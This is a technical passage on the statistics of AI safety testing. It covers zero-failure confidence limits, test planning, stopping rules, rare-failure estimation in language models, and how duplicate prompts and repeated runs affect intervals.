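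Like any interval, this limit applies only to the kind of trial tested. To measure how much test prompts can differ from real use, Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had a textual similarity score of about 0.18 with one another and under 0.06 with the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent deliberate attacks.

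### Two limits that both say 95%

When a test finds no failures in n trials, the upper limit of the exact two-sided 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. People often confuse this with the one-sided upper limit, because both intervals are labeled "95%" and start at zero.

| Trials without a failure | One-sided 95% upper limit | Top of the two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 16.8% |
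| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.22% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% |

A test of 300 trials with no failures supports the claim "below 1%" if the 95% upper limit is one-sided, but not if it comes from a two-sided interval. For 0 failures in 20 trials, the manual for the *ci* command in the statistics package Stata gives an upper limit of 16.8%, with the caveat that this is really a one-sided 97.5% limit because there is nothing below zero to exclude. To put the whole 5% in the upper tail, the user has to request a 90% interval.

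Published sources make this mistake. Advice from Stata (2008) compares the rule of three with software output of 3.7 events per thousand for 0 in 1,000 and calls the two "close enough", although the first is a one-sided 95% bound and the second is the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a hospital study, uses 3/n as the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval and calls it conservative. For nine or more patients, 3/n is below the exact upper limit, so the interval is too narrow.

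As with the choice of interval method, picking the limit after seeing the data reduces coverage. Suppose a tester with 20 trials uses the two-sided 95% interval when there are failures and the one-sided 95% upper limit when there are none. If the true rate is just above 13.9%, the tester's range misses it when there are no failures (5% of the time) and when there are 7 or more (another 1.5%), so coverage is 93.5% instead of 95%. The tester should report the limit by its full name, "one-sided 95% upper confidence limit".

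### Planning a test that can support the claim

Solving the one-sided formula for n gives the number of clean trials that a claim needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To claim that a system's failure rate is below p, a developer needs about 3/p trials if the plan allows no failures and about 4.7/p if it allows one.

| Claim, at one-sided 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one failure is allowed |
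|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Kaur compared the no-failure requirements with eight public test suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100, so none can support "below 1 in 1,000" with one run per prompt. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and a run with no failures on it gives a one-sided limit of 0.57%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a run on AdvBench would still have no failures 59% of the time.

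A result with no failures can also be weak evidence for one failure rate over another. By Kaur's calculation, no failures in 520 trials is 0.77 times as likely at a true rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so the result barely helps show whether a developer has halved the risk. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, so the same result is strong evidence for the lower rate.

Drug researchers use the same arithmetic to decide how many patients to study. If a medicine seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000, a trial needs 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of detecting at least one case (BMJ blog, 2017). But the rule is a poor basis for planning a study if the researchers expect failures. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients, where finding no liver problems would have supported a rate below 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers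 expected about 16 cases anyway, so they added comparison groups of patients who did not receive the drug.

The sample sizes in the table limit the chance of passing a bad system. They don't ensure that a good one will pass. Suppose a developer plans 300 trials to establish "below 1%" and the true rate is 0.5%, comfortably within the claim. The chance of a clean test is 0.995^300, or 22%, so the developer will fail to establish a true claim nearly four times in five. Allowing some failures in a larger test raises the chance of success while keeping the chance of passing a system with a true rate of 1% or more at 5% or less:

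| Failures allowed | Trials needed for "below 1%" | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | 82% | nearly 100% |

A test that allows no failures makes sense only when the developer expects the true failure rate to be far below the claimed one. If the developer expects half the claimed rate, they need a test that allows some failures and has more than six times as many trials to have a good chance of passing.

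### Stopping early and adding trials

All these limits assume that the number of trials does not depend on the results. In an invented example, a tester runs 299 trials to establish "below 1%" and sees one failure. One failure in 473 trials would also meet the target according to the planning table, so the tester runs 174 more, sees no further failures and reports success. For an agent with a true rate of exactly 1%, the chance of no failures in the first 299 trials is 5.0%, and the chance of one failure followed by 174 trials without any is 2.6%. The tester would pass this agent 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the tester keeps extending the test, up to an allowance of five failures, this rises to about 13%.

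Restarting the test after a failure is worse. If the tester blames each failure on a glitch and starts a new run of 299, the agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 22% chance of producing a clean run within five attempts. A reader who sees only the last run can't tell that earlier runs had failures.

Stopping at the first failure causes a different error. The binomial distribution no longer applies, because the number of failures is always one and the number of trials varies. At a true rate of 1%, the observed rate (one divided by the number of trials) averages 4.7%, because runs that end early give very high rates. The binomial upper limit is also higher than its stated confidence requires, although this error is in the safe direction. If the first failure comes on trial 40, the binomial limit for 1 in 40 is 11.3%. The correct one-sided 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/39), or 7.4%, because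 an agent with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing the first 39 trials without a failure.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict the number of responses a model generates for a prompt up to the first unsafe one. Their method gives each prompt a lower bound on this number, which should hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. Many prompts yield no unsafe response before the sampling budget runs out, so the researchers use methods that medical studies apply to patients who are still alive when the study ends. The budget for each prompt may depend on the prompt but not on the responses seen so far, because adjusting it midway would invalidate the calibration. The guarantee holds even if responses to the same prompt influence one another, but the prompts must be drawn independently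 from one population.

The simplest protection is to decide in advance how many trials to run and how many failures to allow, then run every trial and report all of them. A tester who wants to check the results along the way can divide the 5% error probability equally between a few planned looks. With three looks, after 100, 500 and 1,000 trials, each look gets 1.67%, and the upper limit when there are no failures is about 4.1/n instead of 3/n. At 1,000 trials, that is 0.41% instead of 0.30%.

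For looking at any time, statisticians use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every look at once. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why an ordinary interval will not do: its coverage holds only at a number of queries fixed beforehand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a formula that is easy to compute. After n trials, the interval is the observed rate plus or minus

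√(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

The δₙ are the chances of error at each look, and they add up to 5% over an endless series of trials. The formula is valid but very inefficient for rare failures, because the interval is no narrower when the observed rate is near zero. After 1,000 clean trials, it gives an upper limit of 9.5%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 139,000 clean trials.

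*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a narrower interval of the same type and a rule to stop once the whole interval lies on one side of the tolerated rate. The stopping rule is sound, but the interval as printed is slightly too narrow to meet its stated guarantee over an unlimited run if the true rate is near 50%.

A sequential test designed for rare failures, of the kind Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, needs far fewer extra trials. Suppose a tester wants to show that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, and the true rate is probably about 0.1%. The tester keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each clean trial multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or one tenth. The tester may claim "below 1%" as soon as the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score doesn't grow on average,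 so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks. With no failures, the score reaches 20 after 332 trials, 33 more than the fixed plan requires. With one failure, it takes 587 trials instead of 473. However, if the true rate is 0.5%, the score will often never reach 20, so a tester who expects that rate should replace 0.1% with a higher figure.

A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so it stays valid whatever rule ended the test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) makes this argument, and some Bayesians therefore reject the whole concern about stopping rules. The paper warns that choosing questions in response to earlier results, or a model that changes during the test, can still undermine the conclusion. A valid posterior also doesn't protect against repeated looks at a system with one particular failure rate. With a uniform prior,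 the 95% upper limit after 299 trials with no failures is almost the same as the exact one-sided limit, so a Bayesian who extended the test in the way described earlier would also pass an agent with a true rate of 1% about 13% of the time. Bayesian statements are right on average over the rates in the prior, so a regulator who wants protection against every bad system still needs a fixed plan or a sequential guarantee.

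Sequential limits can also bound the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) computes an upper limit on that probability that remains valid at every step. To check the limit, the paper simulates 1,000 tests and compares the limit with the true probability at each step. Each test draws 3,000 sessions at random from a collection of 4,961 whose failure types are known. The limit may be low even for a test with many failures if they are all of familiar kinds, so it complements the failure rate but can't replace it.

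### Rates too low to count

If a model fails once per 100,000 trials on average, estimating that rate to within a factor of about two takes several hundred thousand trials. A few recent methods need fewer trials because they use information from inside the model, but they require extra assumptions.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* supplements its exact intervals with a way to prove that the failure rate on one fixed prompt is at least a certain size. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The possible answers therefore form a tree, and the probability of any answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The method searches for harmful branches and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The search may miss other harmful answers, so the sum is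 a lower limit on the true rate, and it holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence.

The tree is too large to search completely. To decide where to look, the researchers collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers and compute the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets. They use this difference as a "harmful direction", and the search favours branches that are probable and close to it. The search stops following a branch once the partial answer counts as harmful.

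The researchers ran it on three small open models, with a limit of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. When they asked Llama 3.2 3B for bomb ingredients, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. The exact 95% interval at one setting ran from 0 to 4.9%, while the search let them prove that the failure rate was at least about 6 in 10 million. At that rate, ordinary sampling would need about 1.7 million answers on average to find one failure. With Phi-4 and a differently worded request, the proven lower limit was at most about 3 in 100 trillion, and it was zero at the least random setting.

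These results show that harmful answers are possible, but not that they are rare. The upper limit still comes from sampling, and 1,000 tokens yield few answers. The Phi-4 upper limit of 26.4%, for example, corresponds to only about 12 clean answers. To work with so few trials, the method needs access to the model's token probabilities and a grader that never changes a verdict of "harmful" as the answer continues. In most of the experiments, the grader was a list of forbidden words, which meets this condition but can flag an answer that mentions a word innocently. If the harmful direction is a poor guide, the lower limit becomes less useful but remains valid.

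Importance sampling tries to estimate the rate itself. The tester samples from a modified model that fails more often, then weights each failure by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that estimates from 1,000 such samples usually agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that look likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and reports that one form of importance sampling, which searches for triggering inputs, often finds none and returns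 an estimate of zero.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure a failure where it is common and extrapolate to where it is rare. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, an open model that they trained to compare secret tokens without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. The model fails when it uses an ordinary equality test instead. Two thousand runs usually contain no failures, which puts an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate but isn't enough to tell whether the training helped.

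The method needs the model before and after safety training. It compares the two models' token probabilities and reverses the change, continuing past the original model. A parameter α controls the strength of the reversal. The trained model is at −1, the original is at 0, and higher values produce more failures. The researchers generate unlabelled outputs at many settings and measure how far these outputs are from the original model's behaviour. They use this to choose one setting where failures should be common but not yet close to their maximum, and grade 1,024 runs there. In the example, they chose 4.5, and 124 of the runs (12.1%) failed.

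The token probabilities of those 124 failures also reveal how quickly the failure rate changes with the dial. If s is the slope of the logarithm of the rate, the estimate at any lower setting β is

estimated rate at β = 12.1% × exp((β − 4.5) × s)

Suppose s is 1.8, an invented value. The trained model is 5.5 steps away, so its estimated rate is 12.1% × exp(−9.9), or about 6 in a million. A slope of 1.6 would give an estimate three times as high. The estimate depends on the logarithm of the failure rate following a straight line over a range where the tester has seen no failures.

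To test this assumption, Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts, some from 100,000 runs, for 41 combinations of model and coding task. In 37 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4. Direct sampling with the same 1,024 graded runs often found no failures. On the more realistic tasks, one estimate was five times too high, and another was about eight times too low for a rate of 8 in 100,000.

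An error that size could reverse a release decision, and it is dangerous when the estimate is too low. The comparison also left out targets with fewer than five directly counted failures, so it provides little evidence about even lower rates, where the line must be extended further. All the tests used versions of one model on short programs with fixed prompts.

The researchers reweight the same 1,024 runs by importance sampling as a cross-check. This method doesn't rely on the straight line, but the amplified model must produce the same kinds of failure as the real one. On one task the amplified model produced none of the real model's kinds of failure, and the reweighted estimate was almost 80 times too low, while the extrapolated estimate was 1.3 times too high. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning. Neither estimate has the guarantee of an exact limit, so a tester who publishes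 an extrapolated rate of 6 in a million should also print the direct result of 0 failures in 2,000 trials, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.15%.

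## Duplicate prompts and repeated runs

Most of the intervals so far treat the trials as independent, but duplicate tasks can break this assumption. In an invented test, an agent attempts 60 tasks and fails 3, which gives an exact interval of 1.0% to 13.9%. But the file contains only 20 different tasks, each appearing three times, and all 3 failures come from the same one. The agent deletes the files every time it gets that task and never on the other 19, so the second and third copies add no information. The count should be 1 in 20. The rate is still 5%, but the exact interval is 0.13% to 24.9%, almost twice as wide.

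The narrower interval misses the true failure rate too often. Suppose the agent fails on 10% of all tasks like these and always gives the same result on copies of a task. The number of failing tasks then follows a binomial distribution with 20 trials, but the tester enters three times that number out of 60. There is a 12.2% chance that no task fails, in which case the interval for 0 in 60 ends at 6.0%, below the true rate. There is a 13.3% chance that four or more tasks fail, in which case the tester enters at least 12 in 60 and the interval starts at 10.8% or higher, above the true rate. The coverage is therefore 74.5% instead of 95%.

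### Rules for removing duplicates

An exact-match rule removes a prompt only if its text is identical to another's, usually ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. A near-match rule also removes prompts whose similarity to another reaches some threshold. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, applied both rules, with a similarity threshold of 0.9, to harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and kept the first prompt in each set of duplicates. This left 491 of AdvBench's 520 prompts and 385 from HarmBench.

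Larsen's similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of the two prompts. It compares spelling, which can be a poor guide to meaning. "Delete the backup files in the shared folder" and "Don't delete the backup files in the shared folder" score 0.94, although they are opposite instructions. The first prompt scores far lower against "Clear out old backups from the team drive", although an agent would probably treat those two alike. A tester should read a sample of the pairs just above and just below the threshold before settling on it.

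Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are near-identical to another at a similarity threshold of 0.95. Larsen used a lower threshold, 0.9, which would normally catch more duplicates, but removed under 6% of the prompts. Part of the gap arises because Larsen kept one prompt from each set of duplicates, but most of it probably comes from different similarity measures. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also names the measure.

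Overlap between prompts can invalidate a claim that depends on the number of prompts tested. Kaur calculated that a run on AdvBench with no failures supports a failure rate "below 1 in 100", but this holds only if the prompts are roughly independent. If overlap made them equivalent to only 260 independent prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit would rise from 0.57% to 1.15%, which is too high to support the claim.

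The result of a near-match rule can also depend on the order of the prompts. Suppose prompt A matches B and B matches C, but A and C fall short of the threshold. A tester compares each prompt with those already kept and removes it if it matches one. In the order A, B, C, this removes only B. In the order B, A, C, it removes both A and C. The tester should fix the order in advance or treat the whole chain as one prompt.

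The tester should also choose the rule before seeing any outcomes. In an invented example, a threshold of 0.95 leaves 3 failures in 50 prompts (6%), and a threshold of 0.9 leaves 1 in 40 (2.5%). Both thresholds are defensible, so a tester who has seen these results can pick the one that gives the lower failure rate without appearing to do anything wrong. If the duplicates are discovered only after the run, it is best to report the result under both rules.

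Copies of a prompt sometimes give different results, and the tester then needs a rule for which result to keep. The choice can change the quantity that the test measures:

| Result kept from three copies | Average result if each run fails 10% of the time | Average result if each run fails 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The first copy's | 10% | 30% |
| The average of all three | 10% | 30% |
| The majority's | 2.8% | 21.6% |
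| Failure if any copy failed | 27.1% | 65.7% |

A majority rule hides failures that occur in a minority of runs, which are often the ones a safety test is meant to find. Counting a prompt as failed if any copy failed gives the chance of at least one failure in three attempts, which is a valid rate but differs from the single-attempt rate. Keeping the first copy's result is the simplest choice that leaves the single-attempt rate unchanged on average.

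A majority rule makes more sense when the aim is to learn a judge's settled opinion. In *PriorProof*, Somani (2026) asked mathematicians which of two proofs took the less standard route and compared their answers with a computed score. The mathematicians saw 100 comparisons but only 76 distinct pairs, because 12 pairs appeared three times. Somani used each judge's majority answer for those 12 pairs and found that using the first answer instead changed no total by more than one pair. The score agreed with the mathematicians on 11 of the 12, with a Wilson interval of 64.6% to 98.5%. Counting all 36 showings separately would have given 33 of 36, with a narrower interval of 78.2% to 97.1%.

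Somani had included the repeats to check whether the judges were consistent. Three judges each matched their own majority answers in 33 to 35 of the 36 showings. A fourth did so in 28, where random answers would average 27, and spent about seven seconds on each comparison. Somani excluded this judge, but only after seeing the results. Someone running a safety test can plant copies among the answers a human grader scores, use them to check the grader's consistency, and leave them out of the failure count.

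When a test compares conditions, the tester should remove the same prompts from every condition. If duplicates are removed separately for each model, perhaps after discarding trials that crashed, different copies may remain, and the models will no longer be tested on the same prompts. The results should also give the counts before and after removal, such as "1 failure in 20 distinct prompts (3 in 60 trials before removing duplicates)", so that readers can see how much was removed.

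Removing duplicates often leaves cells of unequal size. Suppose a test has 60 prompts on fraud and 60 on self-harm, but only 20 of the fraud prompts and 54 of the self-harm prompts are distinct. If neither cell has any failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit rises from 4.9% to 13.9% for fraud, but only to 5.4% for self-harm. Self-harm prompts now make up 73% of the trials instead of half, so any pooled rate will shift towards the self-harm rate.

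### Duplicates that belong in the count

When the aim is to estimate how often a system fails in actual use, common requests should count for more. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 requests at random from an agent's logs, and 300 of them are the same request to tidy the downloads folder. The agent always deletes the wrong files on that request and never on any other. The estimated failure rate is then about 30%, with an exact interval of about 27% to 33%. Removing duplicates would leave 1 failure among at most 701 prompts, or about 0.14%, and hide a serious fault.

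The 300 copies count as separate evidence here because each was drawn separately at random, and their number reflects how common the request is. The interval would be too narrow if one user had sent most of them, or if the developer had sampled whole conversations instead of single requests. In a hand-assembled test set, the number of copies reflects only the choices of whoever assembled it.

Removing duplicate outputs is a mistake. Suppose an agent receives 20 different harmful requests, refuses 15 of them in the same words, and complies with the other 5 in five different ways. The failure rate is 5 in 20, or 25%. If the tester removes repeated answers, the 15 refusals count as one and the rate becomes 5 in 6, or 83%. Models often refuse in stock phrases, so removing repeated answers tends to delete safe trials. If the failures were repetitive instead, for example because the agent always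 ran the same deletion command, removing duplicates would make the system look safer than it is.

Identical outputs matter when the inputs were also identical. In *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), language models wrote a short plan before bidding in simulated auctions. Of 14,073 plans, roughly 40% were exact copies of another plan by the same model, in the same condition and for an item with the same assigned value. Removing the copies left 8,839 plans. The paper reports its main results with and without the copies, and no conclusion changed. In both analyses, for example, bids were about $0.77 closer to the best bid when the plan described the payment rule correctly.

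The researchers warn that the number of independent observations in a cell is closer to the number of distinct item values than to the number of plans. Item values were whole numbers from 0 to 49, so the 150 baseline plans from each model had at most 50 distinct values. Their method works as a check on precision, but it would distort a failure rate. If an agent gave nine identical safe answers and one unsafe answer to the same prompt, its failure rate would change from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, because the nine safe answers would count as one.

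### Correcting the interval without deleting trials

Deleting copies wastes information if their results sometimes differ, as they often do when the prompts are reworded versions of one another. The alternative is to keep every trial and widen the interval. A group of trials that tend to share an outcome is called a cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the proportion of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. It is 1 if trials in a cluster always agree and 0 if one result doesn't help predict another. If the overall failure rate is p and one trial in a cluster has failed, another trial in that cluster fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is 52.5% when p is 5% and ρ is 0.5.

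The correction follows from the variance of a sum. If a single trial has variance V, the number of failures in a cluster of m trials has variance mV plus a covariance of ρV for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of trials. The total is mV multiplied by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is the actual variance divided by the variance that the same number of independent trials would have. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With three copies of each prompt and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so 60 trials are as informative as 30 independent ones. The standard error is proportional to the square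 root of the design effect, so in this case it is 41% larger than it would be with 60 independent trials.

Even a modest correlation within clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size if the clusters are large. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people, ρ was 0.258 and each prompt had 20 observations on average. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 observations provided as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 variants of a question for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9. Its effective sample size is 127 to 133, and correcting for the clustering widens the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

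If clusters differ in size, the average size approximates m. The size-weighted average, which is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of trials, is more accurate. Suppose ten prompts appear once each and ten appear five times each, which again makes 60 trials and an average of three copies. The size-weighted average is (10 × 1 + 10 × 25)/60 = 4.33. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2.67 and the 60 trials are equivalent to 22.5 independent trials, compared with 30 when every prompt has three copies.

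Kish also gave a formula for the effective sample size when observations have unequal weights:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If copies always agree, each prompt is in effect weighted by its number of copies. For the ten single prompts and ten fivefold ones, the formula gives an effective sample size of 60²/260 = 13.8. This is lower than the 20 distinct prompts because the uncorrected rate depends mostly on the ten repeated ones. If the prompts should count equally, deleting the copies here gives a more precise estimate than keeping them and correcting the interval.

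#### An exact interval for clustered trials

In 1998 the statisticians Edward Korn and Barry Graubard proposed a version of the exact interval for clustered survey data. It uses the effective sample size in place of the number of trials, and multiplies it by the observed rate to get an effective number of failures. Both numbers then go into the beta formula, which accepts fractions. For the 3 failures in 60 trials, the assumed correlation has a large effect:

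| ρ | Effective trials | Effective failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3 | 1.0% to 13.9% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.4% to 19.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.13% to 24.9% |

Removing duplicates is therefore the same as assuming that ρ is 1. An analyst can instead estimate the effective sample size from the data using the clustered standard error, which Miller recommended for language-model tests in 2024. For each cluster, the analyst adds up the differences between the trials' results and the overall rate, then squares the sum. The squared standard error is the total of these squares over all clusters, divided by the square of the total number of trials.

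In the example, the overall rate is 0.05. The three copies of the failing task each differ from that rate by 0.95, so their differences sum to 2.85, which squares to 8.12. For each of the other 19 tasks, the differences sum to −0.15, which squares to 0.0225. The squares total 8.55. Dividing by 60² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if the trials were independent. The effective sample size is r(1 − r) divided by the squared standard error, where r is the observed rate. Here it is exactly 20.

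```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import beta

def clustered_interval(failures, trials, level=0.95):
    # One entry per prompt: its failures and its trials.
    x = np.asarray(failures, dtype=float)
    m = np.asarray(trials, dtype=float)
    n = m.sum()
    rate = x.sum() / n
    variance = ((x - rate * m) ** 2).sum() / n**2
    n_eff = min(n, rate * (1 - rate) / variance)
    x_eff = rate * n_eff
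    tail = (1 - level) / 2
    return (beta.ppf(tail, x_eff, n_eff - x_eff + 1),
            beta.ppf(1 - tail, x_eff + 1, n_eff - x_eff))

clustered_interval([3] + [0] * 19, [3] * 20)       # 0.0013, 0.2487
clustered_interval([3, 1] + [0] * 18, [3] * 20)    # about 0.006, 0.245
```

The last line adds a second task, on which one of three copies failed. Removing duplicates would force the tester to call that task either safe or failed. The correction keeps the observed rate of 4 in 60, or 6.7%, and gives an effective sample size of 24.3.

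The code leaves out the original method's adjustment for small numbers of clusters. With 20 clusters, the adjustment would reduce the effective sample size from 20 to about 18 and widen the interval slightly. Even with the adjustment, the interval lacks the guaranteed coverage of the ordinary exact interval, because the analyst has to estimate the effective sample size from the same data. That estimate is poor when there are few clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that intervals based directly on the clustered standard error were too narrow in that case.

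If a test has no failures, ρ can't be estimated from its results because they are all the same, and the code would divide by zero. The tester can take ρ from an earlier test of a similar system or cautiously assume it is 1. For 60 trials with no failures, on 20 tasks with three trials each, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 4.9% if ρ is 0, 9.5% if it is 0.5, and 13.9% if it is 1, which is the limit a tester should report without an estimate of ρ.

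Correlations from other kinds of test are an unreliable guide. Miller analysed MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for clustering raised its standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so its 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. Miller also analysed RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, where the standard error rose by only 10%.

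Another option is to resample whole clusters. The analyst draws 20 tasks at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and computes the failure rate across all trials of the tasks drawn. The analyst repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. This works well with many clusters and many failures, but it is unsafe when failures are rare. In the example, 98% of resamples include the one failing task at most three times, so the interval runs from 0% to 15%, and its upper limit is well below the 24.9% that the exact method gives for 1 in 20. If the test had no failures, every resample would have a failure rate of zero, and the interval would run from 0% to 0%.

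### What repeated runs can add

Running one prompt several times also creates a cluster. The results may differ because language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times on each of four small open models, with five runs at each of four temperatures. A grading model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

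Higher temperatures made the labels less stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of prompts changed label across the five runs at temperature 0, and 23.6% at temperature 1. A model at temperature 0 always takes the most probable next word, so its answers should not vary. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the grader.

These results show that a single run can mislead a tester about a particular prompt. However, 20 runs per prompt add little to the estimate of an overall rate, since at least 72% of prompts received the same label every time. Larsen correctly based the interval for the share of unstable prompts on the 876 prompts rather than the 17,520 answers each model gave.

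The correlation can also vary between categories in the same test. With Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests for copyrighted text had fewer than 16 of their 20 runs agree, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A design effect estimated for the whole test may therefore be wrong for a single cell.

As the number of runs per prompt grows, the effective number of trials from each prompt approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the correlation ρ for models that graded the same item ten times. It lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten grades were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The same limit applies to failure rates. If ρ is 0.5, running 100 prompts ten times each is equivalent to 182 independent trials, and further runs of those prompts could not raise this above 200. Running 1,000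 different prompts once each would give 1,000 independent trials.

#### The fixed set and the wider population

This ceiling applies only to estimates of accuracy on the wider population of prompts, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. Testers can estimate benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed set of prompts, as precisely as they like by adding runs.

The value of another run depends on how much results vary between runs of the same question compared with between questions. NIST's statisticians separated the two for 22 language models on three benchmarks, using a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI system. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes this work, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly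 consistent on each question, but their results varied more between questions. On problems about the validity of arguments, they were less consistent on each question, and their results varied less between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more with the argument problems, and extra questions would help more with the table problems. The regression gives narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions about the data.

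Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured what happens when an analyst ignores the distinction. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each model five times on every problem with each of two prompts. An automatic judge decided whether each program worked. Many analysts would pool the 495 runs that a model made with one prompt and compute a single interval. For GPT-4.1, which solved 59.6% of the problems on average, the pooled interval was wrong for both targets:

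| Target | Method | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Wilson interval on 495 pooled runs | 8.6 points |
| New problems of the same kind | Resampling problems, then runs within each problem | 18.2 points |
| The 99 problems in the test | Variation between runs only | 4.1 points |

For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set, because repeated runs mostly gave the same result. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, and ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. With the wider intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

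Zhou and colleagues also checked coverage on simulated data modelled on three of the systems. The pooled 95% interval contained the success rate for new problems in only 60% to 72% of the simulated tests, but contained the rate for the fixed set in 99.6% to 100% of them. The 95% interval from resampling problems and then runs contained the rate for new problems about 95% of the time.

Repeated runs are a poor way to gain precision about new problems. Compared with a single run, unlimited runs could have narrowed the interval by at most 14% for the median model in this study, and by at most 23% for the model whose results varied most. These figures come from programming problems at a low temperature, with success rates between about 30% and 87%. Rare unsafe behaviour may have quite a different correlation between runs, so a tester should measure that correlation. Zhou and colleagues suggest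 using two or three runs per problem to do so, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

More runs are worthwhile if new prompts are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per prompt that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget. In terms of ρ, their formula is

best number of runs = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new prompt / cost of a run )

If an expert-written prompt costs as much as 100 runs and ρ is 0.5, the best number of runs per prompt is 10. If prompts cost nothing extra, running each one once gives the most precision.

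The distinction also determines which interval to report if the 60 trials were three runs of each of 20 tasks. For the wider population of tasks, the interval for 1 in 20 (0.13% to 24.9%) applies. For those 20 tasks alone, the pooled interval for 3 in 60 (1.0% to 13.9%) is valid but conservative, as long as the runs of a task don't influence one another.

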